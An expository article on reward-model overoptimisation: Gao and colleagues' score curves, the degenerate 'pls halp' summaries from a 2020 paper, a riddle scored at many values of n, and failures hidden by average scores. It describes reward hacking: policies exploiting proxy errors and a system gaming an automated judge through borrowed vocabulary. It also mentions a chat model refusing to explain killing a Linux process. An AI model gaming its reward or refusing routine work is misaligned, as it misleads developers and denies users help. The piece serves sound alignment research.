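# Whether score curves in reward-model overoptimisation experiments miss bad outputs that a reader would notice

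## How overoptimisation experiments produce their score curves

Reward-model overoptimisation is a failure that appears when developers push a language model's outputs towards high scores on an imperfect measure of quality. The outputs improve at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the quality the developers wanted stalls or falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To study it, researchers plot two average scores against the amount of optimisation: the score they are optimising and a more trusted score they treat as the truth.

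The standard overoptimisation curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper on models of the GPT-3 generation. One co-author, posting as leogao, summarised the paper on the discussion forum LessWrong. A reader there asked whether the team had noticed qualitative trends in the responses as they optimised harder, beyond the text sounding like InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of the same year. The team's reply mentioned an example in the paper's appendix and added, "we didn't do a lot of qualitative analysis". The paper therefore measures carefully how far quality rose and fell, but describes very little of the responses themselves. How much that omission matters depends on how responses are turned into points on the curve.

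### Reward models, optimisation and KL distance

The raw material is the preference comparison. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses to it, and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the usual formulation, the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a labeller would choose one response over the other:

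P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Raw scores therefore have no natural zero, which is why experimenters have to rescale them before plotting two reward models together.

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Optimisation can take two forms. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters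 so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This cycle repeats for many steps. Best-of-n sampling does not change the parameters. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score.

To put both methods on a common axis, researchers measure how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

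KL = average of [log π(y) − log π_init(y)], over responses y drawn from the optimised policy π

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A policy is one nat from the starting policy when its typical response is e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was under the starting policy. At ten nats, the factor is about 22,000. KL is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes its value, but Lambert notes that people in the field call it one for convenience.

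For best-of-n the distance follows from n alone. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by their score, and let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that lie below a given response. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has the density n·u^(n−1), so the log of the probability ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives

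KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL distance (nats) | square root of KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Increasing the number of draws from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats of KL divergence. The formula for this divergence assumes that no two responses tie, but language models do repeat themselves. If a model always gave the same answer to a question, the actual divergence would stay at zero however large n became. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical comparison of optimisation methods, cites Beirami and colleagues (2025) for the general result that the formula gives an upper bound. The plotted position of a best-of-n policy can therefore overstate how far its outputs have moved on prompts with only a few plausible answers.

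### The experiment with a synthetic gold standard

An experiment on overoptimisation has to measure the true quality of the responses at every stage, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, called the gold score, as the true quality. They then studied what happens when someone optimises against a weaker copy of that model.

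The starting policies were GPT-3 models that the team had fine-tuned for two passes over human-written demonstrations. The prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks. For each comparison, the policy wrote two responses to the same prompt and the gold model scored both. The team always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, even when the scores were close, because sampling the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence had given noisier results. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the team held out a tenth of them for testing.

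The team trained proxy reward models on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. The policy is optimised against these proxies, which range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance. Proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The team then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in one set of runs and reinforcement learning in another. The reinforcement-learning runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Many developers add a penalty for KL distance from the starting policy, but the team set it to zero except in runs that studied the penalty itself. The team scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

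After the experiments, the team shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They also rescaled the proxy scores so that the differences between them matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible. A gold score of 0.5 on the plot therefore means half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average, as measured by the 6-billion-parameter gold model. This unit can't be converted into factual errors, surplus words or broken sentences.

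The other operation was averaging. Each point on a curve is the mean gold score of one policy's responses over many prompts. Best-of-n scores are also averaged within each prompt, before the averaging over prompts. The team drew one large set of responses per prompt, rather than a new set for every n, and used an estimator from Nakano and colleagues' 2021 WebGPT project. The estimator in effect averages the scores of the winning responses from all the smaller sets of size n within the large one, which makes efficient use of the samples. Scores for individual prompts change much less smoothly, as the team notes beside the only set of sample answers it prints.

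### The fitted formulas

Write d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold curves well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the optimisation method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it.

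For best-of-n the curve is a parabola. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, which is the peak's position rather than its height.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1, one standard deviation above the start. This happens at d = 2, or four nats, which corresponds to about 147 draws per prompt. The score returns to zero at twice the peak's d, which is four times its KL distance.

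For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the height of the curve is βd. The decline is more gradual, because the score returns to zero only when d is e times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL distance there. The formula breaks down close to the starting policy, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero. The authors acknowledge this and report that alternatives without this problem either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

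As the proxy gets larger, β falls smoothly under both methods. In reinforcement learning, the team could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy showed up as a smaller β. Policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked, though the team tried only two sizes.

Why should quality fall at all? Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both following normal distributions with mean zero. Then a response with proxy score x has an expected gold score of

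x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a proxy score of 2 comes with an expected gold score of 1. Only half of the apparent gain is real, but more optimisation still improves quality, and the curve never turns down. The authors conclude that such simple noise cannot explain their results. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they had seen optimised policies give very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

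That explanation is about features of the text, but the fitted β is a single number that measures how damaging the departure from familiar text was on average. A policy that padded its answers could have the same β as one that fell into a stock template. In the discussion under the summary post, one reader doubted that such effects separate neatly into terms of a formula. The respondent defended the simple noise case and conceded that the rest is "a bit blurry".

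Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, about ten times as much according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, and some of its movement away from that policy is unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a higher gold peak.

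In runs with a KL penalty, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but left the gold score unchanged. The authors read this as equivalent to stopping the training early, but warned that the result seemed sensitive to training settings. (Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.) A reader of leogao's post concluded that the two procedures had produced different policies, since the proxy scores differed, and that the gold model happened to score them alike. The reply offered only a guess, that the extra training steps under a penalty "do something weird". Nobody in the exchange described the two sets of responses, and it is hard to say how they differed without reading them.

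### What the curves are good for

Average gold scores are still a reasonable way to find where extra optimisation stops helping, because having people read enough responses to find that point would be too expensive. If gold scores have a standard deviation near one, the mean of 2,500 of them has a standard error of about 0.02, and producing them takes one pass of a 6-billion-parameter model over each response. Human judges would need to make 2,500 comparisons between two policies to estimate a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point, then another 2,500 for the next point on the curve, and so on for each proxy, data size and method. As the experimenters point out, small effects require even more comparisons.

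This precision also let the team predict results they had not yet collected. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about six nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about ten nats, and the formula still fit. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because the team could not have adjusted the formula to suit the new points. However, the extrapolation is somewhat smaller than the sixtyfold rise in n suggests, since d, the variable in the formula, grew by only 30 per cent. The reinforcement-learning formula had an easier test. The team chose it after seeing the full curves, then checked that a fit to the early part of each curve also predicted the later part. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

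The numbers in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reflect the experimental setup of 2022. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, the PPO settings were mostly defaults, and nearly all the evidence came from one family of prompts, though the paper mentions visually similar results on WebGPT, a question-answering system. It also warns that the trends might break down with models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. The setup leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want, which leogao wrote plausibly contains most of the difficulty in specifying a good objective.

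Evidence from outside the synthetic setup also supports the general pattern. Lambert's September 2026 edition, which still uses the 2022 paper as its reference for the measured effect, also describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The experiment did not need a larger model as the ground truth, but it still measured the policy by a reward model's average score.

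### Other curve shapes

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Wahi summarises, studied selection methods such as best-of-n and described four regimes: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which one occurs depends on where the proxy's mistakes lie. If the proxy score equals the true score plus a constant, the proxy gets every score wrong but still ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-n never lowers average quality. A proxy that ranked responses in reverse would lower average quality as soon as best-of-n had two responses to choose from.

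A small example shows the other two shapes. Suppose that of every hundred responses from a policy, 89 are ordinary, with a true quality of 0 and a proxy score of 0. Ten are good, with a quality of 1 and a proxy score of 1. The remaining one is flawed, with a quality of −1 but a proxy score of 2. The average quality of the selected response then follows the familiar curve, rising from 0.09 at n = 1 to 0.50 at n = 10, then falling to −0.27 at n = 100 and very nearly −1 at n = 1,000. If instead the ten responses with a proxy score of 1 are flawed and the single response with a score of 2 is good, all the signs flip. Quality falls to −0.50 at n = 10, recovers to 0.27 at n = 100 and ends close to 1. An experimenter who stopped at n = 10 would abandon a proxy that works very well at n = 1,000.

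In the familiar version, the curve is near its peak at n = 10, but about one in ten selected responses is already the flawed kind. Someone looking only at the average score at that point would have no reason to check for them.

True quality can also stay flat while the proxy score rises. Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompts to satisfy an automated judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, mostly by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while precision at finding defects did not change. The independent precision measure was enough to show that defect finding had not improved, but someone had to look at the wording to discover the borrowed vocabulary. This is a single case, and it involved prompt revision, not reward-model training.

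### Models that measure worse and models that read worse

Lambert divides overoptimisation into two forms, and the score curves cover only the first. In reward over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps improving while actual quality, according to held-out evaluations or human judgement, eventually declines. Gao and colleagues measured this effect. In qualitative degradation, training can make a model wordy, rigid or sycophantic (too eager to agree with the user), even when no one can measure any exploitation of the reward.

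A reader would notice the symptoms Lambert lists. Early chat models opened with "Certainly!" or "As an AI language model", hedged, repeated themselves and apologised too much. When optimisation goes badly wrong, he describes repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches a wildly wrong answer. Some of these defects would lower almost any gold score. A stock opening phrase might not lower it, particularly if the labellers behind the gold model had no objection to the phrase.

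A reader can notice that a model's answers have got worse without knowing why. Lambert's example is a chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine operation, on the grounds that it was wrong to harm "any other living being". Lambert attributes the refusal to the developers' guidelines for the training data, which set the balance between caution and helpfulness, and says the standing instructions given to the deployed model also played a part. Users at the time blamed too much reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert considers inaccurate. To link such an answer to optimisation, a reader would need the starting policy's answer to the same prompt, and preferably answers from several checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) in between.

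## What the published samples show that the curves do not

Two of the papers that established overoptimisation in language models print some optimised outputs as well as curves. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to judge the summaries. The curve showed a failure, and the samples show what kind of failure it was. Gao and colleagues printed the answers that best-of-n selected for a single riddle, where the gold model scored a wrong answer slightly above the right one.

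### How people judged the summaries

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered an existing dataset of about 3 million posts down to 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). They fine-tuned a model to imitate these summaries and used it as the starting policy. They trained the reward models on comparisons made by hired labellers.

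The team optimised the policy with PPO and subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

R = r(y) − λ · log [π(y) / π_init(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for summary y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The authors write λ as β, which has another meaning in the fitted curves of the 2022 paper. They use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep the summaries close to the text the reward model was trained on.

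To study overoptimisation, the team trained policies with different penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries that Reddit users had written for the same posts, so the gold score in this experiment is a human preference rate. Light optimisation raised this rate. With further optimisation, it fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher rewards went with lower human preference.

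The proxy was an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, rm3. The label counts in the appendix add up to about 47,000 training comparisons. Only about 2,600 of them involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most heavily selected best-of-n summaries in the data, with n = 63, were at 3.2 nats.

The overoptimised samples come from a policy at 250 nats. Over a 48-token summary, that averages about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. The team's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was at 18 nats, where the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.5. The samples therefore illustrate the extreme end of the curve and are a poor guide to the model the team recommended.

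### Eight summaries with one template

The appendix prints eight of this policy's summaries beside the reference summaries. All eight follow a single pattern, which is easiest to see with the parts lined up:

| Part of the summary | Post about taking up gymnastics | Post about a broken fridge | Post about a long spell out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at fault | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" | "kid stubbornly postponees pursuing job" |
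| Why the fault is unreasonable | "despite obvious interest???" | "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" | "despite tried reasonable compromise???" |
| Harm done | "negatively effecting long term fitness progress" | "negatively effecting lease" | "negatively effecting forward employment mobility" |
| Plea | "want change this dumbass … policy pls" | "want change this dumbass … behavior now please pls halp" | "want change this dumbass selfish/lazy attitude now please help pls" |

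All eight samples contain "despite", three question marks in a row, "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght" and the word "dumbass". Six contain "stubbornly", six mention a compromise, and five end with "pls halp".

Very different text could have produced the same low preference rate. Elsewhere in the paper, labellers rated a post's own title as a summary of it. For a post about a mix-up over work schedules, the title "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" got full marks for accuracy and coherence but only 2 out of 7 overall, because it left out too much. A policy that always copied the title would presumably also do badly against the reference summaries, but its developers would have to fix poor coverage rather than the abuse, broken English and stock template in the overoptimised policy's summaries. A labeller comparing one summary with a single reference would mark it down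 for abuse or broken English but not for the template, which becomes visible only across several summaries.

The samples also show that the policy had collapsed onto one kind of output and that its wording was far from anything in the reference summaries. The penalty was meant to prevent both problems, and either alone could have lowered the human preference rate.

Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but add that they "still reflect the rough gist of the post". The references suggest that this is too generous to some of them. One reference says only that a man of 28 would like to learn gymnastics, but the policy's summary says he is stubbornly putting it off. Another describes someone who was laid off almost a year ago and is looking for motivation, where the policy's summary describes a "kid" avoiding work for medical reasons.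 In a third, a girlfriend covers her tracks on social networks, but in the policy's summary she snoops. The template calls for someone at fault, and the policy's summaries include one even when the reference blames nobody.

The table shows the references without the original posts, so some of these details may have come from the posts themselves. A reader can confirm the misspellings and the repeated structure from the table alone, but would need the posts to tell which summaries are false.

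### A possible source of the plea for help

Another experiment in the paper may help explain why every sample ends by asking for something. The team took reference summaries from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added an irrelevant "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher than the altered one only 34.3 per cent of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 74.5 per cent of the time.

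Such a bias could have come from sensible labelling. Labellers had instructions that a summary should match the purpose of the post, with asking for advice as an example. If summaries with a request for advice often won in the training comparisons, a reward model could learn to score such requests highly wherever they appeared. Strong optimisation would then push the policy towards increasingly insistent requests.

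The link is plausible but indirect. The team tested its final reward models on the altered summaries, but the overoptimised policy had trained against the earlier rm3. Rm3 and the final reward model of the same size, 1.3 billion parameters, shared much of their training data, but nobody reports running this test on rm3.

Similar evidence bears on the samples' length. The team asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 86.8 per cent of the time, close to the 88.6 per cent for human judges. When the edit made it shorter, the model did so 63.6 per cent of the time and human judges 76.2 per cent. The model was therefore less likely than people to favour an edit that improved a summary by shortening it. This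 result does not explain where "postponees" came from, and the other published tests don't seem to either.

A summary that ends with a question is not necessarily a sign of overoptimisation. The published samples include several models' summaries of three posts from a relationships forum. Both final policies trained on human feedback end all three summaries with a question, but so does the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, which was never optimised against a reward model. The people who wrote the posts did want advice, so a closing question was reasonable. A reader who saw only the optimised outputs could easily blame the optimisation for a habit the policy had from the start.

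### When the team read behind an average

People read the summaries behind the 2020 preference curve, but the curve doesn't show their reasons because each comparison contributes only a choice. The labelling website had space for explanations, which the team used to investigate a different surprising result, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

On average, labellers rated the first three sentences of an article above its human-written reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspected an error, so they examined a sample of the individual judgements. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it.

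The references turned out to be "highlights" from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline, so the labellers had been right to mark them down. According to the team, excluding the 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about half a point. That figure calls for some caution, because excluding only the references' worst losses was bound to raise their average, and they had won by a similar margin in seven cases. But reading the cases revealed a fault in the reference summaries that the team would not have found by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

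### One riddle at ten values of n

A gold model supplied the scores in the 2022 experiments, so nobody had to read the responses to produce the curves. The sample answers in the appendix let a reader check the scores on one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated the answers, and a 12-million-parameter proxy, near the small end of the range, selected them. The table shortens the longer answers but keeps all the scores that Gao and colleagues report.

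| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams that begins with the stray word "Crime" | −0.1922 | −0.5225 |
| 3 | "Most likely a pipe is having trouble staying full." | 0.0322 | −0.0165 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.2336 | 0.4828 |
| 30 | A claim that something full of holes serves to stir or move liquids | 0.6534 | −0.1543 |
| 100 | "A tornado is usually a swirling cloud of swirling air …" | 0.8968 | −0.3367 |
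| 300 | The same tornado answer | 0.8968 | −0.3367 |
| 1,000 | The same tornado answer | 0.8968 | −0.3367 |
| 3,000 | "A bore hole is a hole drilled into a rock …" | 0.9003 | 0.2733 |
| 10,000 | The same bore-hole answer | 0.9003 | 0.2733 |
| 30,000 | "A pothole is a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity …" | 0.9527 | 0.5490 |

Only "A sponge" solves the riddle. It is the selected response at n = 10, but by n = 30 a sentence that names nothing has replaced it. More sampling cannot bring the right answer back, because the draws already include responses with higher proxy scores.

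The gold model did much better than the proxy on this question. The table has seven distinct answers, and the gold model scored the sponge answer above five of the other six, while the proxy scored it above only two. A researcher watching the gold score would correctly have seen the tornado answer as a decline in quality.

The exception is the pothole answer, which scored 0.0662 higher than the sponge answer. If the table uses the same units as the plots, that is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it is enough to make n = 30,000 look like the best setting for this prompt. The answer describes a hole in a road and the damage it can do to vehicles. A pothole can hold water, but it is not full of holes. The gold model may have shared some of the proxy's errors about what makes a good answer, though one pair of scores is not enough to tell.

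The answers also change in style as n increases. From n = 100 onwards, each one reads like a dictionary entry. They open with "A tornado is", "A bore hole is" or "A pothole is" and run to more than twenty words, while the correct answer has two. But length alone cannot explain the proxy's scores, because the ramble about mussels is the longest answer and has the lowest score from both models. The proxy may have given confident definitions higher scores, or the three answers may resemble each other by chance. Someone would have to read the winning answers to many other questions to find out.

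### How much one riddle can support

The riddle illustrates the caption's warning that single questions do not follow the averaged trend cleanly. Its gold score drops from n = 10 to n = 100, then rises to its highest value at n = 30,000. A reader who took this question as typical would conclude that heavy optimisation eventually raises the gold score, but the averaged curves show the opposite at high n.

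Part of the unevenness arises because each row of the table shows only one winner. The repeated answers suggest that the team kept adding draws to a single set, and that nothing between the hundredth and the thousandth draw beat the tornado answer. The estimator behind the curves averages over many possible winners at each n, so even a curve for this riddle alone would probably be smoother than the column of gold scores.

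The paper does not explain how the question was chosen. Even if it was chosen at random, one wrong answer reveals little about how common such errors are, because it is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate as low as 5 per cent. The averaged curve could correctly show where quality peaks across the full set of prompts, despite the gold model's mistake on this question.

The riddle shows that the gold model can score a wrong answer above a correct one, even when the correct answer is two words long and easy to check. Estimating how often this happens would require repeating the comparison on many questions with known answers.

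### The samples that neither paper printed

Neither paper prints a random sample of outputs from every point on its curve. Stiennon and colleagues include what they describe as non-cherry-picked samples from their final policies, and they refer readers to a website for more. They call the overoptimised summaries "examples" and do not explain how they selected them. The eight summaries are so alike that a different selection would probably look much the same, but the share of outputs that followed the template is unknown.

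The bigger gap is that the paper contains no summaries from the middle of the curve, either from the policies just before the human preference rate began to fall or from those partway down. A reader cannot tell whether the template appeared gradually or all at once. "What should I do?" might have served as an early warning if it had already become more frequent while labellers still preferred the optimised summaries. But if the whole template appeared only near 250 nats, it would be of little use for deciding when to stop.

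The riddle's answers run up to n = 30,000, half the largest n the team tried, but they cover only one question, one small proxy and one optimisation method. There are no corresponding samples from the reinforcement-learning runs. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward to be similar in quality. Matched samples would show whether the summaries were alike or had different faults that labellers disliked equally.

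In the 2020 paper, the team also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimise for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked earlier and at a lower level than when the team optimised against its reward models. The curves put both kinds of optimisation on one scale, but a summary with too many borrowed words would need a different correction from one in the "pls halp" style.

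The experimenters could have printed such samples with little extra generation, since they already had responses for every point they scored. Outsiders can now produce some of these samples themselves. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarisation work's gains with models of several sizes and released their checkpoints and code. With a weaker KL penalty, the same code could in principle produce the intermediate policies whose summaries are missing from the original paper.

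## What an average score leaves out

The gold model scored a wrong answer to the riddle slightly above the right one. Even if every gold score were correct, their average would still leave out much of what a reader would notice. A few terrible outputs barely change the average, two policies that write quite differently can have the same average, and it doesn't show how similar the outputs are to one another.

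### A few very bad outputs

Consider an invented policy at two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, its outputs have an average gold score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. At the later one, 97 per cent of the outputs are as good as before, but the other 3 per cent have collapsed into loops or broken text and average −2. The new mean is

0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × (−2) = 0.716

The curve has dropped by 0.084, and the experimenter first has to work out whether the drop is real. If the collapsed outputs also have a standard deviation of 1 around their own average, the standard deviation across all outputs is 1.11. The mean of 1,000 outputs then has a standard error of about 0.035, and the mean of 100 outputs has one of about 0.11. With 100 outputs, the drop is smaller than the standard error. With 1,000 it looks clearer, but the earlier mean is uncertain as well. The difference between the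 two means has a standard error of 0.047, so the drop is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. (Using the same prompts at both checkpoints would help, because some of the variation between prompts would cancel out.)

With 10,000 outputs from each checkpoint, the drop would be more than five standard errors, too large to attribute to sampling noise. The experimenter still wouldn't know what had happened, because the mean would also be 0.716 if every output had become 0.084 worse. Few readers would notice a uniform loss of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but they would notice a collapsed output immediately. Someone who sent 23 prompts would have about an even chance of getting at least one collapsed output.

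Higher scores on the other prompts can hide the drop altogether. If the ordinary outputs had improved from 0.8 to 1.0 between the two checkpoints, the mean plotted on the curve would have risen to 0.91. An experimenter who chose checkpoints by average gold score would then have picked the later one, even though it fails on 3 per cent of prompts.

A failure of about this frequency occurred in a project at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, to deal with false claims in its own long answers. Their system uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to flag claims that are probably false. The model then maintains, corrects or retracts each flagged claim. The system inserts any correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues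 writing from there. Other probes supply most of the reward for reinforcement learning.

The full system, which chose the best of 32 candidate responses for each flagged claim, reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent compared with the original model. But in about 3 per cent of answers, the model wrongly rejected the premise of the question and could not recover. When given a prompt about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real US Supreme Court case, the model first corrected its own false statement about a raid on a logging operation. Later it wrote that it did not know of any such case, then repeatedly described the case and immediately retracted what it had written.

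Prasad and colleagues attribute these breakdowns to the inserted text, which the model had not been trained to continue. The breakdowns are therefore not overoptimisation in the sense of the 2022 experiments. The team could not simply stop inserting corrections, because 35 of the 58 percentage points came from how the inserted text changed what the model wrote next.

The 58 per cent figure could coexist with such failures because the team counted each true claim that the model wrongly withdrew as one additional error. Withdrawing a minor date therefore counts the same as denying that the case under discussion exists. The appendix also shows that training made the model much too willing to withdraw claims. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it between 29 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the run, but the trained model almost never did. This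 is not surprising, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim. These withdrawals had little effect on the average, since the probes wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer, while the original model made more than 17 false claims per answer. But if that one claim was the premise of the question, withdrawing it could ruin the whole answer.

Several other checks in the paper could not have revealed the problem. The trained model's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a blind judge, preferred the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, but that test used answers without inserted corrections. Inserting corrections would probably not have helped much, because even if the derailed answers always lost and the others won half the time, the trained model would win 48.5 per cent of comparisons. With 999 pairs, the standard error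 is 1.6 percentage points, so the result would still look like a tie.

The average number of checkable claims per answer could also easily have misled the team. It was 59.1 for answers with inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Prasad and colleagues reasonably interpret the fall as a sign of greater caution. However, if 3 per cent of answers had contained no checkable claims, that alone would have lowered the average by 1.9, or about two-fifths of the fall. Readers cannot tell from the average alone whether a model is a little more careful everywhere or sometimes stops answering.

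The team also checked the labels on individual claims and corrections by hand in more than 500 randomly chosen examples. But an answer can be useless as a whole even when every label in it is right. The authors describe the breakdowns as "rare but salient", which also fits most failures that an average hides.

### Different policies with the same gold score

In their reinforcement-learning runs with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each and varied only the strength of the penalty. At a given KL distance, the runs had matching gold scores but different proxy scores. A commenter on leogao's post inferred from this that the policies differed despite the matching gold scores.

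If two policies' average proxy scores differ by more than sampling error, the policies must respond differently to at least some prompts. Policies that respond to every prompt in the same way would get the same average from any fixed scorer, apart from sampling error. This holds even if the proxy is wrong about which policy is better.

The commenter expected the gold scores to stop matching if the proxy were much better. A large enough proxy with enough training data would approximate the gold model, so a policy that gained more proxy score per nat of KL distance would have to gain more gold score too. leogao suspected that the extra training steps were responsible, and suggested that the policy might have used them to exploit the proxy's mistakes. In that case, the additional proxy score did not reflect any gain in gold score, and a better proxy would not give it.

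If the first explanation is right, the penalised policies improved in some way that the proxy detected but the gold average missed or offset. If the second is right, they produced more of whatever the proxy wrongly rewarded, such as padding or an overused phrase, without getting worse overall. A reader might have been able to tell which is right by comparing the two policies' answers to the same prompts, especially if they started with the prompts where the proxy scores differed most.

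Another commenter asked how far an early-stopped policy and a penalised policy were from each other, rather than from the starting policy. leogao did not have that figure. It would have been useful, because two policies can each be four nats from the start and still have very little in common. But it would not have described how the two policies differed. As Gao and colleagues note, a small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance.

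The two policies' gold averages may match because the gold model gave them similar scores on every prompt, or because one policy scored 0.3 higher on half the prompts and 0.3 lower on the other half. Developers would want to know if the second explanation were true, especially if the lower scores were all on one kind of request.

Even on a single prompt, two answers can have different faults and get the same score. Suppose one policy answers a programming question briefly but leaves out a step, and another gives a complete answer that is four paragraphs too long. A person might reasonably consider the answers equally good, and a perfect gold model would then give them the same score. That score would be right, but a developer would need to make the first policy more thorough and the second more concise.

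The KL-penalty result may not hold generally. leogao had seen other training settings where the gold curves did not match, but had also seen the effect recur in other environments. That uncertainty affects any advice about KL penalties, but not the argument about averages, which requires only one pair of runs with equal gold scores and different proxy scores.

### Answers that are acceptable one at a time

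Write x₁ to x_N for the prompts in an evaluation and y₁ to y_N for the policy's responses. The average gold score is

R = (1/N) · [r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(x_N, y_N)]

Each term in R depends only on one prompt and the response to it, so similarity between responses cannot affect R except through their individual scores. A policy with ten equally good ways to open a story gets the same average whether it rotates through them or always uses the first.

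Optimisation can make outputs less varied. If one of ten possible openings scores 1.01 and the others score 1, a policy gets the highest average by always using the higher-scoring opening, and using any of the others lowers it. A KL penalty counteracts this during training, but the plotted gold score does not include the penalty.

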